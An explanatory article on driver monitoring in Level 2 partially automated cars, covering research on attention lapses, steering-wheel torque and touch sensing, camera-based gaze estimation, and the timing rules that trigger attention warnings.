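# Driver monitoring and the enforcement of attention in Level 2 vehicles

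## What must the driver of a Level 2 vehicle do, and why does attention lapse?

A Level 2 vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates itself while its driver watches the road and stands ready to step in. Most carmakers now offer this partial automation on at least some models, under names such as BlueCruise (Ford), ProPILOT Assist (Nissan), Super Cruise (Cadillac) and Autopilot (Tesla). The driver remains fully responsible for the driving but has very little to do, and people in that position tend to stop paying attention. Carmakers address this with driver monitoring, which uses sensors and software to check whether the driver is present, attentive and ready to act, and responds when the driver is not.

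### Level 2 and its neighbours

A Level 2 system combines two driving aids. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a minimum distance from a slower vehicle ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane.

SAE International, an engineering society, defines the levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the car could drive itself anywhere. Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and the driver does the other. At Level 2 the car does both at once under the driver's constant supervision. At Level 3 the car does all of the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car requests it.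 Automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings do not count as driving automation, because they help only for a moment and leave the rest to the driver.

In its summary chart, SAE (2022) tells the driver of a Level 2 car that "you must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety". SAE counts that person as driving even when their feet are off the pedals and their hands are not steering. A hands-free system, which lets the driver release the wheel in some conditions, is therefore still Level 2 and requires the same supervision. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, says in *Advanced driver assistance* that a Level 2 system can never replace the driver.

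### Supervising takes more than looking

Suppose the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car. The driver must see the car, recognise that the automation will not avoid it, and steer or brake in the seconds that remain. Without automation, a driver would brake on seeing the stopped car. A Level 2 driver has watched the system slow for traffic many times, and must also predict whether it will slow this time.

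Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, staged this event on a test track. Seventy-six drivers supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits and that they had to intervene when needed. Then the lead car swerved aside to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead, and the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

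Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the video to time each driver's reactions. The object first came into view over a crest about 11 seconds away, and then the lead car hid it, so most drivers had an early hint. Those who crashed were generally later to show surprise, reach for the wheel and steer. A third of them hit the object without a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Nearly all (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act.

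In everyday use, "paying attention" covers four things that this experiment helps to separate: hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, mind on the road, and readiness to act.

A driver can hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other, so holding the wheel doesn't ensure attention. On the test track, a hands-on rule did not visibly reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers under the rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Pipkorn and colleagues say holding the wheel might help in a different emergency, such as an abrupt steering error, which a driver could correct by reflex.

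Having eyes on the road only means looking at it, which the drivers who crashed were also doing. A driver whose mind is on the road follows the traffic and understands what it requires them to do. Drivers can look ahead while planning dinner, or see an obstacle clearly and assume the car will handle it.

Readiness to act is the ability to steer or brake in the time available after understanding the situation. A driver with a laptop on their knees may lack it even while following the traffic closely, whereas an attentive driver whose hands lie free in their lap may have it. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) allows for hands off the wheel if they are ready to grab it and the driver's eyes are on the road. Sensors can register hands and gaze fairly directly, but a car can only infer whether the driver has understood the situation.

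### Why people watch a reliable machine badly

Psychologists have studied failures of watch-keeping since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem. They call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for it in a simulated automated car, where participants' only task was to watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly as the drive went on.

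Long drives make people less alert in ordinary cars too, so the decline alone does not show that automation is to blame. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Greenlee and colleagues, also 40 minutes long, that found no significant overall difference in hazard perception between Level 2 and manual driving. But performance deteriorated more in Level 2 as the drive progressed.

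Attention lapses partly because time passes and partly because the automation performs consistently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and monitored a set of systems that an automated routine was also checking for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions. Its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

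When monitoring was the participants' only task, though, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. This suggests that complacency is partly a choice about where to direct attention, and that people with something else to do watch a machine less closely if it behaves the same way every time. A Level 2 driver officially has no other task, but can easily find one on a phone.

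The two experiments gave different results for people whose only task was to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues found that such people did well, while Greenlee's drivers got steadily worse. If competing tasks cause most lapses in attention, keeping phones out of drivers' hands would help a lot, but it would not if watching itself wears people down. Greenlee's task is much closer to driving, so a carmaker would be wise to plan around that result.

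Researchers also disagree somewhat about how monitoring wears drivers down. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) emphasizes monotony. The highway gives drivers little to respond to, automation removes most of what remains, and vigilance drops because so little is demanded of them. Greenlee's participants, however, rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful. Both descriptions may fit the same driver, since it is hard work to stay attentive with almost nothing to do.

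None of this fully explains why a driver would look straight at an obstacle and wait. Pipkorn and colleagues offer an explanation based on looming, the growth of an object's image as one approaches it. In their account, a driver in manual control brakes or steers when the image grows more than expected, while a driver who expects the automation to brake tolerates more growth before acting. Consistent with this, drivers who reported high trust that the automation would handle the obstacle steered a median of 1.10 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.91 seconds for those who reported low trust, and all 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, when a crash could have influenced their ratings, and the experiment did not test the looming account itself.

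Telling drivers about the automation's limits does not seem to be enough. Lee and colleagues put 48 drivers in a simulator and told them that the automation could not respond to any road hazard. When driving manually, most participants reacted to pedestrians and turning cars before these became actual hazards. In hands-free Level 2 driving, they more often reacted afterwards. The simulated road was a city street with a 30 mph limit, while the hands-free systems on sale are mostly used on motorways, so the size of the effect may differ there.

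The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. Familiarity may even increase inattention. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a road study in which drivers using Volvo's Level 2 system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

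Some owners also overestimate what their cars can do. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. In it, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The groups also differed in age and sex, so the gaps do not measure the effect of design alone.

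Victor and colleagues use the established term "irony of automation" for the way drivers become less attentive and less able to resume control as automation improves. A carmaker that makes its lane centering smoother may therefore need stronger driver monitoring.

### The monitoring loop

Driver monitoring runs in a loop while the automation is on. The car senses turning force or touch at the steering wheel, or uses a cabin camera to estimate where the head and eyes point. Software checks the reading against a rule, such as a maximum number of seconds with the hands off the wheel. If the driver breaks the rule, the car issues an attention reminder, which may be a message on the instrument panel, a chime, a vibration, a tug of the seat belt or a pulse of the brakes. If the driver responds, the loop starts again. If not, the car escalates its warnings and then withdraws the automation.

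If the driver does not respond, the car escalates. It adds further kinds of alert, and some cars then slow to a crawl or a stop and call for help. The last step is a lockout, which prevents a driver who has ignored the alerts from using the automation for the rest of the drive or longer.

If a car switched off its steering assistance while the driver was unresponsive, nobody would be driving. IIHS therefore requires the system to keep steering and controlling speed until the driver has taken over, and only then to lock the driver out of it. Of the systems in the 2022 survey, only Autopilot and Super Cruise had a lockout. Around 40% of their users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, though some of them had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout.

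In the Volvo experiment, a test leader in the back seat did the job of the monitoring software, watching the driver on video and triggering reminders for long or repeated glances away from the road. Drivers in the hands-on group also got a written message after more than five seconds without a hand on the wheel, and the message with a sound after more than ten. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

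Part of the reason is timing, since a reminder that comes after ten seconds is too late for a hazard that allows three. But reminders can influence how the driver spends the half hour beforehand, and that period mattered in the study by Pipkorn and colleagues, where 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the drive. Drivers who responded slowly to the reminders were also at higher risk. A monitoring system may therefore identify many of the drivers most likely to fail, even though it cannot detect the mistaken expectation that makes them fail.

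### Who oversees these systems in the United States

IIHS tests and rates vehicles but has no legal authority, and relies on publicity and voluntary agreements with carmakers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can set binding vehicle safety standards, investigate defects and order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot require anyone to make them.

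The NTSB used that limited power in March 2026. Its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* documents two collisions in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running BlueCruise struck stationary vehicles at highway speed. Afterwards the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford for stronger federal performance standards for partial automation and for driver monitoring that detects distraction better, among other changes.

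## How does a car check the driver through the steering wheel?

Cars check for the driver's hands in two main ways. A wheel-torque check detects the small turning forces that hands apply to the steering wheel, and a capacitive wheel sensor detects a hand's touch electrically. The torque check is older and cheaper, because it uses a sensor the car already has for its power steering.

### Measuring the force of a hand

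Electric power steering measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel so that its motor can add the right amount of help. It uses a torsion bar, a rod between the steering wheel and the rest of the steering gear. When the driver turns one end and the tyres resist at the other, the rod twists slightly. The twist multiplied by the rod's stiffness gives the torque, or turning force, in newton-metres (Nm).

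Bosch's torque sensor has a stiffness of 2.0 to 2.5 Nm per degree and a resolution of 0.015 Nm, according to its data sheet. A light one-finger push of one newton along the rim of a wheel 38 cm across produces 0.19 Nm. That twists the bar by less than a tenth of a degree, but it is about twelve times the smallest change the sensor can register.

In a parked car, this is enough to tell a held wheel from a free one. Driving is harder, as Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues (2020), in *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors*, explain. They work for JTEKT, a maker of steering systems. Bumps in the road and the steering motor both twist the bar from below. The steering wheel is also heavy enough to lag behind when the motor turns the column, which twists the bar even if nobody is touching the wheel. In their equation:

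measured torque = driver's torque − (wheel's inertia × wheel's angular acceleration)

When the wheel is still, the last term is zero and the sensor measures only the driver's contribution. Disturbances can outweigh that contribution when the automation is steering or the car is on cobblestones. The JTEKT engineers therefore model the wheel in software as a mass on a spring, compare the model's predicted reading with the real one, and attribute the difference to the driver.

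### One threshold and two timers

The software compares this estimate with a threshold. Moreillon and colleagues set theirs above the largest error that sensor bias and friction can cause, so that the estimate never exceeds it when no one is touching the wheel. When the estimated torque exceeds the threshold, the software registers "hands on" within about a tenth of a second.

The software registers "hands off" only after the torque has stayed below the threshold for just under two seconds. The delay is needed because someone holding the wheel passes through zero torque whenever they change from pushing left to pushing right. The method made no errors in two demonstrations at 20 km/h, one on cobblestones and one with the automation swinging the wheel from side to side. But the recordings lasted about half a minute or less, and the driver gripped the wheel firmly, so they are weak evidence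 of how the method would perform with a relaxed hand on a long drive.

Other engineers adjust the threshold during driving. *Development and Validation of Hands-off Detection Function for Steering Wheel* (2025) describes one that depends on how rough the road is. Pyeon, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Driver's Hands on/off Prediction System Using In-Vehicle Data*, replaced the torque threshold with a neural network that uses the wheel's angle, the column torque, and the speed and current of the steering motor. It detected 95.7% of changes between hands on and hands off within two seconds, taking about 0.4 seconds on average. It was right only 87% of the time when each tenth of a second was judged separately. The training and test data came from three drivers, though tests on two new drivers gave similar results.

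A second, much longer timer sets how long the driver may go without a detected hand before the first attention reminder. The carmaker chooses the interval, and few publish it. One full set of figures appears in the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), about a 2014 Tesla Model S that hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018. With the software then installed, a driver on a divided highway with no vehicle ahead would have met this sequence, shown here for a steady 70 mph (31.3 metres per second):

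| Event | Seconds since last detected torque | Metres travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Visual warning | 120 | 3,756 |
| First audible warning | 135 | 4,226 |
| Second audible warning | 145 | 4,539 |
| Third audible warning; car begins slowing to a stop | 150 | 4,695 |

When the car was following another vehicle, the first warning came a minute later, and the car would have covered 6.6 km before it began to slow. Between 8 and 25 mph, the driver had ten minutes before a warning. The Culver City car detected no torque on the steering wheel in its last 3 minutes 41 seconds, but it gave no warning in that time, having slowed to below 25 mph in traffic.

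Those intervals no longer apply. By the time of the NTSB's report, Tesla had cut the low-speed wait to two minutes. A United Nations regulation that many countries outside the US apply requires the first warning within 15 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 470 metres. Kia's *Hands-off warning*, a manual page for its Level 2 Highway Driving Assist, gives the wait only as "several seconds". A message then appears, followed by a red steering-wheel symbol with a sound. If the driver still does not take hold of the wheel, the car cancels the assistance.

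In the Tesla, any detected torque cancelled the warnings and reset the count. Fortune (2017) reported on the NTSB's investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Six times on that trip, the car sounded a chime and then detected the driver's hands for one to three seconds. With the intervals in the table, the car would have travelled almost 3.8 km after one such touch before the next visual warning.

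### A missed hand and a meaningless force

A torque check can miss a hand that is on the wheel. On a straight, smooth road the automation does the steering, and a driver who rests a hand lightly on the rim may add no measurable force. Kia warns owners of one 2026 model that the hands-off message may appear if they hold the wheel very lightly.

The Culver City driver told investigators that he had kept touching the wheel while resting his hand on his knee. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or other device in his left hand. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected torque for 78 seconds. The torque record can't show whether his hand was on the wheel the rest of the time, because a light, still hand looks the same in it as no hand at all. "Hands-on time" figures from such cars therefore measure how long there was detectable force on the wheel.

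Engineers could detect a still hand on the wheel by having the steering motor shake the wheel slightly and checking whether it responds like a held wheel or a free one. Moreillon and colleagues rejected this method because it can make the steering feel worse to drivers. Lowering the detection threshold would also detect more hands resting lightly on the wheel, but the system could then mistake road vibration for a driver's hand.

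The opposite error is to accept a force unrelated to the driver's attention. The NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without assessing the road. Better signal processing does not solve this problem, because even a perfect detector would confirm only that a hand is on the wheel. Drivers can also deliberately fool both kinds of wheel sensor.

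### What a touch sensor fixes

A capacitive wheel sensor does not need the driver to push. Hollmer and Fischer (2023), in *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks*, built one from a conductive mat wrapped around the core of the wheel. The mat acts as one side of a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, in a circuit that oscillates at a steady frequency. A hand on the rim raises the capacitance and so lowers the frequency:

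f = 1 / (2π√(L(C₁ + C₂)))

Here L is the inductance of the circuit's coil, C₁ is a fixed capacitance and C₂ is the capacitance of the mat. The size of the change depends heavily on the driver's body, so a fixed threshold is unreliable. Some designs adjust the threshold to recent touches, but after several light touches it can fall so low that a hand hovering near the rim counts as contact. Hollmer and Fischer instead trained a small neural network on how fast the capacitance changes.

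Their prototype detected every grip with one or two hands but was less reliable with fingertips. It recognised touches with two or four fingers reliably at the ten and two o'clock positions, except on the inner side of the rim, where a seam holds the fingers away from the mat and it missed two-finger touches altogether. It also had trouble where the spokes join the rim, most of all at six o'clock, about where the Culver City driver said he usually rested his hand. With two fingers, it registered a touch in 0.11 to 0.29 seconds and a release in 0.03 to 0.06 seconds, compared with two seconds for a release with the JTEKT method.

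Gloves, moisture and temperature changes are among the conditions that disturb touch sensing, according to *Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection*, a thesis Kudale and Zhou (2026) wrote with Volvo Cars. Volvo uses a capacitive mat and sometimes adds the torque signal, which can support the reading when a driver wears thick gloves. Hollmer and Fischer describe a different combination, which Volkswagen has patented. When the torque reading strongly indicates that the driver is steering, the car records the capacitance at that moment and uses it to calibrate the touch sensor.

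Moreillon and colleagues argue that torque is still the better signal because it reflects steering, and therefore control, while touch shows only contact. They have a commercial interest in that view, but they are right about the distinction, since a touch sensor will register a hand that is resting on the rim but not steering. A capacitive sensor can reduce false alarms, but it reveals no more than a torque sensor about where the driver is looking.

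### When a nudge switches off the steering

Torque sensing has a further difficulty that touch sensing largely avoids. A small force on the wheel can indicate that the driver is present, and a larger one can indicate that the driver is taking over. The car has to allow for both, since a driver swerving around an obstacle must be able to overpower the automation. Engineers have long used torque to detect when a driver is taking over. *Systems, methods and computer program products for lane change detection*, a patent first filed in 2007, covers a method that disengages the lane-keeping force once the driver's torque passes a threshold.

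When a reminder appears, a driver who is already holding the wheel lightly must push hard enough for the sensor to register a hand but not hard enough to override the steering, and the dashboard shows neither limit. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says that Tesla's Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, and that these attempts switched off Autosteer, its lane-centering function. A driver who feels resistance may well push harder. The Culver City driver had noticed that Autopilot sometimes disengaged while he was holding the wheel.

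Such an override cancelled only the automated steering. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control stayed on and kept the car at speed, so the drive could feel much as it had before, even though nobody was steering. A driver who does not notice the change has mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which automated functions are on. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) acknowledges this risk, listing drivers who "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled" among the dangers of misuse.

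The driver has little time to notice the override. If the nudge leaves a car pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane at 70 mph, the car drifts sideways at about 0.55 metres per second. A car 1.85 metres wide, centred in a standard 3.66-metre US lane, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in about 1.7 seconds. In most of the crashes that NHTSA put in this category, the impact came less than five seconds after the override.

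NHTSA inferred from the circumstances that these drivers had switched off Autosteer by accident. It did not report how many of them were answering a reminder, and a driver could apply the same torque by shifting in the seat. A driver answering a reminder can switch off Autosteer unintentionally because both actions involve applying torque to the wheel, but how often this happens is unknown.

Carmakers can make an accidental override less dangerous. The other systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes an optional setting, which Tesla added later, that makes an accidental override cancel cruise control as well as lane centering. The car then slows noticeably, which alerts the driver. A capacitive sensor addresses the cause of these overrides, because the driver can answer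 a reminder by touching the wheel without pushing it.

### Why carmakers chose torque, and who still uses it

Carmakers use the steering torque sensor to check for the driver's hands mainly because it costs little. The power steering already contains the sensor, so they can add the check in software. Pyeon and colleagues, one of whom works for the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, say that detecting hands from existing steering signals adds almost no cost. They also point out that if a dedicated wheel sensor breaks, the car cannot detect hands until someone replaces it. A torque sensor also takes no pictures, so carmakers avoid customers' objections to being filmed in their own cars.

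The method also suited systems that required hands on the wheel, because it directly checked whether drivers were following that rule. Moreillon and colleagues went further and called hands on the wheel the most reliable indicator of a driver's ability to control the car. That is hard to accept for a Level 2 system, because drivers who were holding the wheel still crashed on the test track.

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes steering wheel monitoring as the "predominant method" of ensuring engagement, and as inadequate. That finding is based on crashes from 2016 onwards, so it may overstate how common the method is in the newest cars. Torque sensing is still in use, though. *Hands-Off Detection*, a product page from the steering supplier Nexteer, advertises a system that is already in cars. Kia's 2026 manuals suggest that even a single brand uses both torque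 and touch sensing, since one manual warns about a very light hold, a warning typical of torque sensing, and another warns about gloves, which is typical of touch sensing.

NBC Connecticut reported that Tesla's driver monitoring still included steering-wheel torque sensors in May 2024, alongside a cabin camera in newer cars. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla's recall notice to owners, also covers cars that have Autosteer but no cabin camera. Those cars can monitor the driver only through the steering wheel.

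## How does a camera judge whether the driver is watching the road?

A cabin camera can check where the driver is looking, which no sensor in the steering wheel can do. Software finds the driver's face in each picture, estimates where the head and eyes point, and works out whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or their lap. It then applies a rule about how long the driver may look away from the road, though errors can occur at every stage of this process.

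### From infrared light to a gaze zone

The camera usually sits on the steering column or dashboard, close to lamps that shine near-infrared light on the driver's face. People cannot see this light, so the camera works at night without dazzling anyone. Miller, Herbers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring*, examined two such systems from road trials that General Motors funded. Both reported, at least ten times a second, where the driver was looking.

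The software first locates the face and its main features. For *SGAP-Gaze*, Sharma and Chakraborty (2026) trained a detector on 2,200 labelled pictures of 481 drivers to find the face, eyes and iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. The position of the iris within the eye opening shows which way the eye has turned. If the detector finds only one iris, the software infers the position of the other, because the eyes normally move together.

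The software also estimates head pose as three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nodding up or down) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder). Eye direction is the angle of the eyes relative to the head. One established way to measure it uses the infrared lamp's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the reflection moves much less than the pupil, so the gap between them indicates where the eye is pointing. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* that this method can be very accurate in theory but needs dedicated hardware and a cumbersome calibration for each person. Most recent research uses a neural network trained to estimate gaze directly from pictures of faces.

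Head pose is the easier of the two to measure, since the head is large and stays visible when glasses or shadows hide the eyes. But it can be badly misleading on its own. For up-and-down movements, roughly:

gaze angle = head angle + eye angle

*Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, by Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, describes a fallback rule for moments when the software can track only the driver's head. The rule counts the driver as attentive if the nose points broadly forward and no more than 22.5° downward. A driver could look at a phone in the lap, 40° below the horizon, by lowering the head 10° and the eyes another 30°. The rule would miss this glance, while a system that also measured the eyes would register the full 40°. Conversely, a driver who sits with the chin lowered by 25° and looks up at the road would count as inattentive.

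Head pose is still useful alongside the eyes. Cao and colleagues tested two versions of their network, one given only the face image and one also given the head angles. On a dataset that neither version was trained on, adding the head angles cut the average error from 9.10° to 6.93°.

To work out where the driver is looking from the angle of their gaze, the software needs a three-dimensional model of the cabin, divided into zones such as the windscreen, mirrors, speedometer and dashboard. It extends a line from the driver's eyes and finds the zone the line meets. Head position matters because a tall driver and a short one look at the same mirror along different lines.

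### How accurate is the estimate?

To measure a camera's accuracy on the road, researchers compare its estimate of where the driver is looking with the reading from eye-tracking glasses the driver wears. One public dataset made this way, Look Both Ways, contains about seven hours of real driving by 28 people. Sharma and Chakraborty collected another from 35 professional drivers in Kanpur, India. Cao and colleagues used Look Both Ways, general collections of face pictures, and a driving simulator. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) instead aimed to judge whether a driver in a simulator was ready to take over from the automation.

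| Source | Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chakraborty | Look Both Ways, six drivers new to the software | Average error in gaze angle | 6.04° |
| Sharma and Chakraborty | Kanpur roads, drivers new to the software | Average error on a 1280 × 720 picture of the road | 96 pixels (6.55% of the diagonal) |
| Cao and colleagues | MPIIFaceGaze, faces of people who were not driving | Average error in gaze angle | 4.06° |
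| Cao and colleagues | The same faces, after training on a different dataset | Average error in gaze angle | 6.93° |
| Cao and colleagues | Simulator, 804 glances at highlighted objects | Correct object or region | 96.27% |
| Cao and colleagues | Look Both Ways, after calibration to each recording | Correct object or region | 84.82% |
| Rezaei and Azarmi | Simulator, three cameras | Correct "ready" or "not ready" | Up to 95.8% |

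An error of 6.04° moves the estimated point of gaze by about 8 cm on a surface 75 cm from the eyes, and by 5.3 metres on a road 50 metres ahead. That is accurate enough to tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in the lap, but not which lane the driver is looking at, because 5.3 metres is wider than a lane.

The average error also doesn't show where the estimates are least accurate. In the Kanpur data, the error was 83 pixels when drivers looked at the middle of the scene but around 330 to 350 pixels when they looked at its far left or right edge. Drivers rarely look there, and those glances made up less than 1% of the test pictures, so they barely affect the average. Yet a monitoring system may need to classify sideways glances correctly more than any others.

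The software scored 84.82%, but drivers were looking at the road surface in 86% of the frames that Cao and colleagues scored, so a program that always answered "road" would have done slightly better. The software was right 80% of the time for cars, people, bicycles, signs and traffic lights together, and 47% of the time for traffic lights alone. It had also used 30% of the frames in each recording to adjust to that driver and camera position, which made the test easier than one with a new driver.

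The software does well with these objects partly because it favours a person or a car over the sky or a building when the estimated gaze falls near several objects. Without that preference, matching the gaze to the nearest object got only 61% of the important objects right on real roads. The preference is sensible on average, but in a warning system it could credit a driver with seeing a pedestrian whom the driver had overlooked.

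A Level 2 car needs only to detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road. Miller and colleagues tested how well the General Motors systems did this by comparing their output with human reviewers' labels of the driver's gaze in more than 600,000 video frames. The systems did relatively well when drivers looked forward, but were less reliable at telling glances at mirrors and other driving-related places from glances at places unrelated to driving. A car with this weakness can mistake a mirror check for distraction, or the reverse.

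### How long may the eyes stay away?

The simplest decision rule is a single-glance timer. It starts when the driver's eyes leave the road, triggers a reminder if they stay away too long, and resets when they return. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* gives the usual justification for a limit of about two seconds: drivers typically look away for no more than about 1.6 seconds, and glances longer than two seconds significantly raise the risk of a crash.

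According to Miller and colleagues, the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded people's everyday driving, found that the risk of a crash or near-crash at least doubled when glances away from the road totalled more than two seconds. The total matters because a driver reading a message tends to glance down several times, and a timer that resets whenever the driver looks up doesn't add those glances together.

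Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety, defines distraction as either a single glance away from the road of at least three seconds or more than ten seconds of looking away within any 30, according to *Designing an Experimental Platform to Assess Ergonomic Factors and Distraction Index*, a study of police vehicles.

AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, uses a buffer that, according to NHTSA, represents how much information about the road the driver has. As Kircher and colleagues describe it, the buffer holds at most 2.0 seconds and drains while the driver looks away from the "field relevant for driving", roughly the view through the windows within a 90° circle ahead. When the driver looks back, the buffer starts refilling after 0.1 seconds, which allows time for the eyes to refocus and the mind to return to the road. If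 the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted.

Suppose the buffer drains and refills at one second per second. A driver with a full buffer looks down at a phone for 1.2 seconds, looks up for half a second, and looks down again for 1.2 seconds:

| Driver's eyes | Duration (s) | AttenD buffer at the end (s) | Single-glance timer at the end (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the phone | 1.2 | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 1.2 |
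| On the road | 0.5 | 0.8 + (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2 | 0 (reset) |
| On the phone | 1.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 | 1.2 |

AttenD classifies this driver as distracted after 2.9 seconds, 2.4 of them spent looking at the phone. A timer with a two-second limit would never trigger, however often the driver repeated the pattern. Euro NCAP's ten-second total would detect the distraction, but only after about 14 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 91 metres in 2.9 seconds and 438 metres in 14.

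With these constants, a driver must look at the road for 1.3 seconds to make up for a 1.2-second glance. Someone who alternates between the road and a phone must therefore look at the road slightly more than half the time to avoid a warning. Because driving requires glances at the mirrors and speedometer, AttenD doesn't drain the buffer for the first second of these, so a 1.2-second look at the speedometer drains only 0.2 seconds.

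The stricter rule produces more warnings. Seven people drove a Saab with AttenD for an average of 4,350 km each and received an average of 564 warnings, or about one every 8 km, even though the designers suppressed warnings when the car was below 50 km/h, braking, signalling or steering sharply. The number varied widely between drivers. Nobody independently judged which warnings were justified, so the trial can't show how many were false alarms.

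Sjöblom (2015), in *Algorithm Design for Driver Attention Monitoring*, points out that AttenD also demands as much attention at 5 km/h in an empty car park as at 80 km/h on a busy highway. The 50 km/h cut-off prevents warnings in the car park, but AttenD still applies the same standard on an empty highway as on a crowded one.

*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* presents a later version that tries to solve this with several buffers. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* explains how they work. The windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments each have a buffer that fills when the driver looks there and drains when the driver looks elsewhere. The rates depend on the situation, so the mirror buffer can matter more near a slip road, where other cars may be merging. If any buffer runs empty, the algorithm classes the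 driver as inattentive. It would therefore eventually flag a driver who only stares straight ahead, which the original version would not.

Miller and colleagues used a simpler method that gave each zone a weight. A second spent looking at the instruments or rear-view mirror counted as a third of a second of inattention, a second on a side mirror or window as two-thirds, and a second anywhere else off the road as a full second. Their first version made far more errors below 25 mph than above, because attentive drivers look around much more at low speed. After they took speed into account and tried 20,000 combinations of settings, a buffer rule outperformed their neural networks overall, although it still classified some attentive drivers as distracted. They suspect the networks had too little training data.

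Even a good gaze rule does not measure the danger ahead. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) compares several methods of deciding when a driver needs a collision warning, using human observers' judgements as the standard. AttenD with gaze alone averaged 0.606 across its success rates for cases that needed a warning and cases that did not, while guessing would average 0.5. The best method added the driver's attention to a conventional forward collision warning. It warned in 73% of the cases that needed a warning and stayed silent in 71% of those that did not. The sample was small, and AttenD's score rests on only nine correctly identified cases that needed a warning. But the comparison supports the intuitive idea that looking away for a second matters more when the car in front is braking.

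The same camera can also look for signs of drowsiness. *Simultaneous Analysis of Driver Behaviour and Road* describes a 2006 infrared system that tracked the percentage of time the eyes were closed, how long each closure lasted, how often the driver blinked and nodded, the position of the face, and whether the gaze was fixed. A normal blink is brief, so longer closures and a rising share of time with the eyes shut suggest that the driver is falling asleep. A rule that checks only for distraction can miss this, because closed eyes have no visible gaze direction and a drowsy driver's head may still point at the road.

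### When the camera loses the eyes

The 2006 system worked well at night but much less well in bright daylight, when sunlight interferes with the infrared lighting, and it had no solution for sunglasses. Sunglasses that block infrared light hide the eyes completely, and reflections on ordinary lenses can cover them. Kircher and colleagues avoided such problems by recruiting only drivers without glasses, heavy mascara or beards, but a carmaker can't choose its drivers this way.

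Newer software reduces the problem but has not eliminated it. Sharma and Chakraborty found that their largest errors often occurred when the driver blinked or when motion blur, poor light or reflections hid the iris. The software then relied mainly on head orientation, so it may miss a driver who looks down without tilting their head.

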